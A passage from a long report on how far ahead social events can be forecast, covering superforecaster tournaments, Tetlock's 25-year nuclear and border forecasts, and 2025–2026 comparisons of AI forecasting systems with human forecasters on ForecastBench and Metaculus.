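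At the same rate, another seven months would have turned $1.9 million into more than $100 billion. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could repeat his success, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, has a commercial interest in AI forecasting because the company sells a forecasting system. He predicts in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that markets like Kalshi "will soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems".

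If the founder is right, he made his money while few others had the same ability, and he is losing his advantage as the ability spreads. The stock-market evidence fits this account. The original studies of McLean and Pontiff's signals covered 27 years of data on average, so many of the patterns seem to have lasted a long time before publication. An investor who found one early and kept it secret could probably have used it for years, though only in small amounts, because large purchases move the price even when nobody else knows why they were made. On prediction markets, according to Astral Codex Ten, a person can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the bets correct the odds.

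However, widely shared intelligence can make share returns harder to predict while extending the prediction horizon for elections. When investors buy a share because they expect it to rise, based on some signal, they push up its price now and remove the later rise. When they bet on an election, they change the odds but usually not the votes. If capable AI systems come to dominate Kalshi, their profits should shrink because the odds have become more accurate, and everyone who reads the odds will have a better forecast.

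### Where reactions hardly matter

A forecaster can ignore reactions to a forecast when their effect is small compared with the forecast's ordinary error. This is often true of slow demographic change. A government that expects its population to age can raise the pension age or admit more migrants, but most of the people who will be over 60 in twenty years already live in the country.

Births are easier to influence, because a government may pay parents more if a forecast shows too few children. But couples still decide mainly based on their own money, health and wishes, and any extra children won't change the number of people over 60 for more than sixty years.

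## How far ahead skilled people have forecast

People who forecast the same events from the same news differ widely in accuracy. If social prediction has an intrinsic limit, the gap between good and poor forecasters should shrink as the horizon approaches it. Large tournaments have tested this up to about a year ahead, and one small study has tested it up to 25 years ahead.

### The Good Judgment Project

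From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for five research teams. The teams answered hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute this success to the selection of talented people, training, teamwork, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts.

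The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it moved the most accurate 2 percent into elite teams and called them **superforecasters**. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70 percent of them kept that status the next year. If luck alone had put them there, only about 2 percent would have kept it.

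Skill also varied among the other volunteers. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years, excluding the elite teams. The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used in this report. The average volunteer scored 0.15, while someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored about 0.27. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 worst on the remaining 174.

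Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, describes an unpublished figure from the project that plots forecasters' accuracy against the number of days before a question closed. Accuracy is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Just before the close, all forecasters were nearly perfectly accurate. About 375 days before it, ordinary forecasters were close to 0.5, while superforecasters were well above it and about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

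Since AUC ignores overconfidence, the ordinary forecasters' result means that a year ahead they could hardly tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The superforecasters could tell them apart, working mostly from the same public news. A horizon of about a year is therefore not an intrinsic limit for questions of this kind.

Tetlock has also expressed the gap in days, and Kokotajlo cites two versions. In the book *Superforecasting*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as regular people did at about 80. These comparisons suggest that the best forecasters could forecast three to five times as far ahead. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the superforecasters' accuracy barely changed between 125 and 375 days, so a tiny difference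 in the scores can shift the matching number of days by months.

Tetlock's company reports a similar gap on later questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) finds that, at every time horizon, its superforecasters had a lower average error than the public forecasting on its open website. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this result. Its figures also suggest that the two groups often missed the same surprises. When the public was completely certain and wrong, the superforecasters had a smaller error because they were less sure, with an average score equivalent to giving the wrong answer a 78 percent chance.

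### Why forecasts improve as a deadline approaches

The project's curve doesn't show how quickly foresight declines, because many of the questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date. Such questions get easier as the date approaches, even for a forecaster who learns nothing about the causes of the event.

Suppose that a region has a 50 percent chance of a large earthquake in any given year, and that the risk is the same every day. Nobody can foresee an earthquake, but everyone knows when one has happened. On 1 January, a forecaster who knows only this rate gives a 50 percent chance of an earthquake by the end of the year. If none has come with d days left, her forecast should be

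chance of an earthquake = 1 − 0.5^(d/365)

Once an earthquake has happened, she says 100 percent. If she does this for many such regions, her scores improve as follows:

| Days left | Her forecast if no earthquake has come | Average Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 183 | 29% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A forecaster predicting a year's earthquakes becomes more accurate as the year goes on only because more of it lies in the past. A graph of her accuracy would rise from guessing to near-certainty, but she predicts tomorrow's earthquakes no better in December than in January.

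The tournament closed a question as soon as the event happened, which removes the cases where the forecaster already knows the answer. But counting days back from the close creates another distortion. If no earthquake strikes a region, its question closes on 31 December, and 30 days earlier she gives a probability of 5.5 percent. If an earthquake strikes in the middle of the year, the question closes that day. Thirty days before that, 31 December is still about 212 days away, so she gives 33 percent. She therefore gives the higher probability to the region that has the earthquake, without any ability to predict earthquakes.

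These effects make the slope of the curve hard to interpret, but they explain less of the gap between the two groups, because both faced the same deadlines. Some of the gap near the close could come from diligence in updating forecasts. A volunteer who says 50 percent in January and never revises it doesn't benefit as time passes, and the volunteers Mellers and colleagues studied averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question. A year before the close, everyone has had little time to revise, so the gap then is better evidence of foresight.

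The far end of the curve also rests on less data. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and none for more than 418 days. If later years were similar, only a few questions can have contributed to that part of the curve. Those questions may also have differed in difficulty from the rest, which would distort the comparison across distances. Following the same questions from opening to close would avoid this problem.

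Critics also object that the choice of questions determines the shape of the curve. At every distance, accuracy would have been high if the tournament had asked whether the sun would still exist, and low if it had asked about coin tosses. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed said that IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 percent. That excludes much of what everyone can predict years ahead, such as peace between France and Germany. The curve therefore describes uncertain events in the news, and a different selection could have produced a much longer or shorter horizon.

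Open Philanthropy thinks the flat stretch in the superforecasters' accuracy is at least compatible with a fairly slow decline beyond a year. But it points out that most of the project's forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about accuracy at ten years.

### Experts at five years

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock ran a smaller tournament for experts, in which most forecasts were for one to five years ahead. In a passage of *Superforecasting* that Kokotajlo quotes, he wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" and that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious. Open Philanthropy checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than it had assumed from such remarks. The scores compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with a group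 of forecasts mostly for three to five years ahead, so they couldn't show how far ahead the experts could predict.

The hard questions included economic ones, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Tetlock and colleagues recall that the experts had trouble beating the base rate on macroeconomic indicators, changes of leader and changes of policy. The experts' horizon for macroeconomic indicators may have been very short.

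However, better forecasts were possible. Kokotajlo reports that, over the tournament as a whole, simple extrapolations of each country's past trend beat every group of experts, and formal statistical models did better still. These models used far less information about politics than the specialists had, so the specialists must have made poor use of what they knew.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

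The tournament also included a few questions that looked 10 and 25 years ahead, which Tetlock's team could not fully score until 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list. They also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede.

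Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, 11 in 1997, and 9 specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. The average Brier scores were:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
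| Nuclear status: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base rates are hard to beat because the researchers calculated them afterwards from the actual outcomes. Nobody in 1988 could have known that 12 percent of the nuclear questions would end in a change within 25 years. Even so, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had half the error of the base rate at 25 years. By the definition used here, their prediction horizon was longer than 25 years.

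The specialists' advantage came from knowing which countries to worry about. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, but the specialists' resolution was twice as high (0.046 against 0.023). One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea in 2006.

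Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a nuclear bomb involves well-understood engineering problems, while political science has found no comparable rules for when a border will move. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. The base rate's error grew by the same amount in both subjects, 0.08 between horizons of 5 and 25 years, so the difference can't come simply from borders becoming more uncertain. The researchers propose that accuracy lasts longer in subjects where experts already have an advantage at short range.

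The timing of the events suggests a further reason. The questions asked what would happen *within* 25 years, so a forecaster could earn a good 25-year score by foreseeing something that was about to happen. Pakistan's test, for example, came one year after the 1997 forecasts. If we count the 1988 and 1997 questions separately, five ended in a change of nuclear status. Four of those changes came within ten years of the forecast, and the fifth, North Korea's test, came 18 years after the 1988 forecasts. Four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, so the border questions were a harder test of distant foresight. On those questions, the forecasters' lead over the base rate fell from 0.04 at ten years to 0.02 at 25.

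The nuclear specialists had to judge which countries would still have no declared bomb after 25 years, and they rightly gave low probabilities to Brazil and Sweden. But this was the easier part, since someone who gave every candidate a zero percent chance would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, only slightly worse than the base rate.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. They project that nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50 percent after 100 years, and that border forecasters would do no better than that forecast soon after 50 years. A constant 50 percent is very easy to beat for rare events, since it scores 0.25 when the base rate scores 0.17 or less. The border forecasters might stop beating the base rate well before 50 years.

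### How far to trust the 25-year result

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and they say they asked easy questions in "a placid period of history". Few people in 1988 expected any skill at 25 years, so the researchers added 25-year questions only when an opportunity arose. The samples were tiny, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The study shows that some forecasting skill can extend decades ahead, but not how common such skill is.

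Forecasters also made a mistake that affects long-range predictions in particular. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is

total risk = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10 percent risk over five years therefore becomes 41 percent over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10 percent for five years raised their later estimates by less than this. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. So part of the difficulty of forecasting far ahead comes from errors in simple reasoning that people could learn. These errors did little harm in this study, since the forecasters' calibration was already good, but they would matter more for risks that build up over a century.

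The forecasts could also be checked against only one history, while the music and game experiments described earlier could be repeated. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25. The others said 13 and 18 percent. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. We can't tell from 25 years without an attack whose estimates were closer to the real risk. Even if the risk had been 5 percent every year, there would have been a 28 percent chance of no attack in that time.

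Other near misses would have changed the ranking less. Iran came close enough to a bomb that the researchers recalculated the scores as if it had built one. The specialists' lead grew slightly, because they had thought an Iranian bomb more likely than the generalists had. When the researchers assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also got the bomb, everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists still led.

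### What the better forecasters have in common

A more intelligent forecaster might see further, or simply be better at every distance within the same horizon. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project took intelligence tests before they began, so the researchers could compare their results with their accuracy. These are the correlations that Mellers and colleagues found, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

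| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| One hour's training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that differences in intelligence account for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is probably higher in the general population, because the volunteers were unusually able. They scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of whether people resist an obvious but wrong answer. Kokotajlo notes that a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are so similar. For example, if the volunteers' intelligence varied half as much as the public's, the usual correction would raise 0.22 to about 0.41.

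The link also weakened over time. Scores on a test of abstract pattern recognition correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but at only 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. This fits an idea that Mellers and colleagues had wondered about beforehand, that practice might reduce the effect of differences in ability. However, the later questions may also have depended less on reasoning, and two years is a short time to observe such a change.

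Frequent updating had the strongest link with accuracy, but this is weak evidence about how far ahead people can forecast, because someone who updates every week makes more of her forecasts close to the event, with fresher news. Mellers and colleagues removed the benefit of updating by analysing only each person's first forecast on a question, and the links with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork remained strong. Since a first forecast is usually the one made furthest ahead, this is better evidence that ability helps people forecast further ahead. The same characteristics predicted accuracy on questions that took a short, medium or long time to resolve, so within the tournament's range there was no clear sign that ability stopped helping as the horizon lengthened.

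Some of these advantages are easy to pass on. The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams, so the resulting differences in accuracy can be attributed to the training and teamwork. The training took less than an hour, and according to Kokotajlo it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. It taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They had unusually good working conditions as well as talent, so their lead over ordinary forecasters overstates what intelligence alone contributes.

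More information can't be the whole explanation either. Tetlock has said that the project beat a prediction market inside the US intelligence services by 25 to 30 percent, although the analysts who traded there had access to classified material. That result is for the project's combined forecasts, so it doesn't show that any single volunteer beat the analysts. But it does suggest that using public news well can matter more for accuracy than having access to classified material.

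### Noise, bias and information

Tetlock's group later divided the gains in accuracy into three parts. *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction, such as overrating the chance of war every time. *Noise* is random variation, as when a forecaster says 40 percent on Monday and 60 percent on Friday without learning anything new. *Information* is the part of a forecast that varies with what will happen. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* reports that reducing bias explained only about 25 percent of the improvement from the project's interventions. The rest must have come from less noise and more information.

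The distinction matters for the prediction horizon because a forecaster with no bias, noise or information would forecast the base rate. Suppose the base rate gives an error score of 0.16, and a forecaster's knowledge about events five years away would lower it by 0.03. If noise adds 0.04, she scores 0.17 and seems to know nothing. Without the noise, she would score 0.13. Reducing noise can therefore extend her horizon as far as her information allows, but going further requires information that she doesn't have or hasn't recognised.

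Averaging many people's forecasts removes much of the noise because their random errors partly cancel out. In the 25-year study, Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most at the longest range. They also tried a more complex method, which assumes that each forecaster knows something the others don't and pushes the combined forecast further from the base rate. With enough forecasters, the complex method worked best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters still disagreed at 5 and 10 years partly because they had different knowledge, but that their disagreements at 25 years were mostly noise.

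If so, a group of experts can easily extend its horizon by averaging its forecasts, but pooling their knowledge adds little more to forecasts 25 years ahead. A more capable forecaster would need to find signs of distant events that none of them had noticed. Tetlock and colleagues think that such signs may be simple. They suggest that one might reproduce the specialists' nuclear forecasts by knowing only whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at risk, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions could stop it. They argue that expertise depends less on computing power than on asking the right questions. For borders, nobody in the study seems to have known the right questions, and a forecaster who discovered them might forecast much further ahead than either group did.

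The human record can't show how likely greater intelligence is to extend the horizon of social prediction. The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 weren't given intelligence tests, so the only long-range comparison is between people who knew a subject well and people who didn't. The tournaments that measured intelligence covered forecasts only up to about a year ahead, and nearly all their participants were above average in intelligence.

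## AI forecasters on questions not yet resolved

The forecasting tournaments of the 2010s compared people of fairly similar intelligence. AI systems allow comparison across a wider range of ability, because they have improved quickly from one generation to the next. The safest tests use questions that nobody can answer yet, since no system can have read the outcome in its training data. On such questions, AI forecasters were clearly behind the best human forecasters in 2025 and roughly level with them in 2026. But nearly all of these questions resolved within a few months, so we learn little from them about whether AI can predict further ahead.

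### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records of subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The rest are *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For each dataset question they give up to eight, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead, according to a ForecastBench (2025) presentation.

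With each market question, forecasters also see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty, and on market questions it does this by subtracting the market's own error:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

If the market forecast is 70 percent, a system's forecast is 80 percent and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. The leaderboard then converts average scores into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to someone who always says 50 percent and 100 to someone with perfect foresight.

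A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. A preliminary board ranks systems after about ten days, using only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one of them still did in April.

The human baseline is a single set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing the two groups depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

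### The parity finding of July 2026

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model, scoring 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in model scores and expected AI to catch up around November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The leading system came from a start-up, Cassi AI, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. For each system, the institute calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's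 system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't establish a difference. That doesn't mean performance is equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap. At a p-value of 0.15, a modest superforecaster lead remains quite plausible.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because computers have an obvious advantage at looking up data series. It warns that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that they may shift as more questions resolve. It also cautions that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have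 published results yet.

### Parity with whom?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that AI had caught up with how superforecasters performed two years earlier, in 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to resist the claim, but the conditions it describes are relevant to the comparison. The 2024 superforecasters answered a large number of questions under time pressure, mostly worked alone, and seldom updated their forecasts. On average about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment assigns at least 16 to even its simplest commercial jobs and lets them discuss and revise their forecasts.

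Teamwork and frequent updating were both associated with better accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so this objection is fair against any claim that AI now equals people at their best. It is weaker as a defence of the individual superforecaster, because the institute compared AI with the median of several people's forecasts, which already removes some of the noise in each person's judgement.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying the market. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of 122 matched the price exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, measured how much a price is worth. These are the Brier Index scores in August 2026:

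| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Copying the market price therefore achieves about four fifths of Cassi's improvement over always answering 50 percent. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. So Cassi and the superforecasters improve on the market price by the same amount.

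Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market and that none did reliably better. Among so many forecasters, a few would beat the market by luck, so Dominus set a stricter standard than for a single test. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to meeting it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, each of which would have passed a single test.

Dominus argues that the ordinary test is fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before they made any forecasts, but less well for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already reached the top of the ranking. Dominus also describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw, but the scores use a price that is ten days newer and slightly more accurate, so some of the 442 may have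 done no worse than the price in their prompts.

A forecaster that fails to beat the market can still have skill as defined here, because market prices usually beat the base rate. But a system that copies the price has the market's prediction horizon and provides no independent evidence. The Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve and found them about equally accurate. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

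Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. They were right, but at 90 percent the market's Brier score would still have been only 0.01. It takes many such decisions to show that the superforecasters had better judgement and weren't just bolder.

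### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, the forecasting site, has repeatedly compared its best human forecasters with AI systems on the same live questions. In the latest comparison, from January to April 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The AI systems forecast in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best AI systems using other questions, and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast.

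On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

bots' score = 100 · ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the averages per question:

| Season | Bots' score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
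| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the professionals had given 70 percent to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 would mean the bots had given it about 57 percent, and the latest score would mean about 69 percent. After four quarters without clear progress, the bots had nearly matched the professionals. The remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

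Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. This may be partly because the rules let the professionals read one another's forecasts, while each bot worked without seeing the other bots' forecasts.

### Winning a cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament open to people and machines. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

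A tournament win is weaker evidence than Metaculus's comparison of professionals with bots, because whoever finishes first among many entrants is partly lucky. If 100 entrants are equally good and 20 of them are AIs, an AI will win one tournament in five on average, and AIs will take at least three of the top five places about 5 percent of the time. Metaculus avoids most of this luck in its comparison by choosing the teams before looking at the questions that count.

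The Cup also awards points for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favors a bot that updates its forecasts reliably. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot using Anthropic's Claude placed 33rd against 1,130 people. It placed 33rd again when compared with only the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had answered fewer. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, either. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author now thinks AI is close to human performance.

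### Better reasoning or faster research?

AI forecasters may have improved because their underlying models reason better, because they search more widely, or because their makers average several runs. Metaculus's own 65 bots all use the same prompt, which makes it possible to separate some of these causes.

Eight comparisons ran the same model with a standard and a higher amount of reasoning before each answer. The version that reasoned longer scored better in all eight. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average score against the other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256, though the pairs answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent. This is good evidence that reasoning matters when the information is the same. However, the extra reasoning used more computing power, so the results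 don't show what a more intelligent system would do with the same amount.

Metaculus also tested DeepSeek-R1 with eleven different search arrangements. No provider was clearly best, and the version without search was not clearly worse than the version with Metaculus's usual news service. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from information. On a sample of 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi, models did best with both news and market prices and worst with neither.

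Averaging bots' forecasts helped a little. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse because they included weaker bots. Bot makers have also become better at organising the work. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. A bot with a single prompt came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best such bot in spring 2026 came 18th of 173.

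*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against crediting the language model with every gain. In some of the systems it covers, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the useful part was something else, such as a statistical model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) suggests that AI may also have an advantage because it is less randomly inconsistent than people and can compare a case with far more past examples. Greater consistency would let AI make fuller use of the same information, while comparing more examples might also help it recognise patterns that people have missed.

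For now, much of AI forecasters' advantage seems to be speed. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travel plans for another, which people could have done but few would have bothered to do.

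Reading results that officials have already published improves a forecaster's knowledge of the present. This can be enough to answer a question that closes next week, but it doesn't extend the prediction horizon, which is measured from the latest information used. Wide reading may also help at longer range if it reveals slow changes that others have overlooked. Where small errors grow exponentially, though, reducing the initial error by a given factor adds only a fixed amount of time to the horizon.

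Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating foresight by giving every model the same news and prices. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market and 0.219 for Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model. GPT-5's lead over the market is well within the margin of error, but its lead over Llama-4-Scout is not. Models evidently differ in how well they forecast from the same information, although some of the difference may come from facts they learned in training.

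### Does the advantage last at longer range?

ForecastBench's dataset questions run up to ten years ahead, so the institute could eventually measure how AI and human accuracy decline as the horizon lengthens. It does not seem to have published scores split by horizon. Good Judgment notes that most of the questions resolved so far have the shortest horizons.

The parity finding also rests on short-range forecasts from Cassi. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, and the institute announced parity on 16 July, so every outcome in that entry's score was known within 67 days. The superforecasters' forecasts had been open for two years, so their score could include outcomes six months and a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment is meant to make such scores comparable, but it can't show how well Cassi would forecast a year ahead. The May 2026 entry can't be tested directly at one year until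 May 2027, or at ten years until 2036.

The Metaculus comparisons don't cover longer periods, since the spring questions all resolved by May 2026 and the Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. Nobody has tested this properly, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

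Yang and colleagues split live results by how long before the outcome each forecast was made. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when they forecast well in advance, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached because traders reacted faster to news. We would expect the opposite if AI's whole advantage were speed. The models saw the market price, so their early forecasts had improved on it.

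But we can learn little about long-range social forecasting from this result. Sport made up 76 percent of the events, and Yang and colleagues use a week as their example of forecasting far in advance. Markets may also be less accurate early on because few people have begun to trade. If so, the models were correcting a poor price that skilled people could have corrected too.

The ranking of AI forecasters can change when they forecast just one day earlier. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared models' forecasts of unreleased economic statistics with the consensus of professional economists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.029 behind the consensus on the study's scale when judged on its last forecast, and 0.132 behind when judged on its forecasts from a day before the release. GPT-5's result changed little between the two. A model's accuracy close to the event is therefore an unreliable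 guide to its accuracy further ahead.

### When more capable models do worse

Simulated and historical data allow tests at longer range. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models predict quantities, such as the number of measles cases, instead of answering yes-or-no questions. For each quantity, a model gave a range of values with their probabilities. They scored the whole range with a measure equivalent to adding up Brier scores at every possible threshold, from "more than one case" upwards, and compared each model's accuracy with its score on a general index of capability.

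On records of American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, more capable models made more accurate forecasts two weeks ahead, with a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. The correlation reached zero by eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16 weeks, meaning that more capable models tended to make worse forecasts. The same reversal occurred in the strategy game Freeciv, where the correlation fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest.

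Merrill and colleagues attribute this to growth that speeds up and then suddenly ends. The more capable models identified exponential growth and extended it, which pushed their highest estimates far above the eventual outcome. On simulated epidemics that an intervention brought under control, the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear but ended in a similar crash, it was 0.61, so crashes alone didn't cause the problem. The same failure occurred in forecasts of American house prices before the crash and in forecasts of hyperinflation. For Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate was about seven million times too high. Its response included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecast followed the trend anyway.

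Yes-or-no scores can hide such errors. If the question is whether prices will at least double, a forecaster who expects them to rise tenfold gets the same score as one who expects them to triple, provided both assign the same probability to "yes". In Freeciv, the correlation at the longest distance was 0.45 when the researchers used Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute plans to add questions about ranges of values.

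These results are a reason for caution about one kind of quantity, but they don't prove that greater intelligence shortens the horizon in general. In Freeciv the models received a description of the game, but in the other main tests they received only numbers, without labels or news, and had little time to reason. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a Covid-19 series, the more capable models became the better forecasters, though they may have recalled the pandemic from their training data. Information about the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked.

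Influenza showed no such reversal, probably because its outbreaks grow less explosively. The problem may not arise for quantities that grow more slowly, such as population. But debt, prices and technology sometimes grow exponentially for years, and a forecaster looking far ahead has to judge when the growth will stop.

### Questions with an "if"

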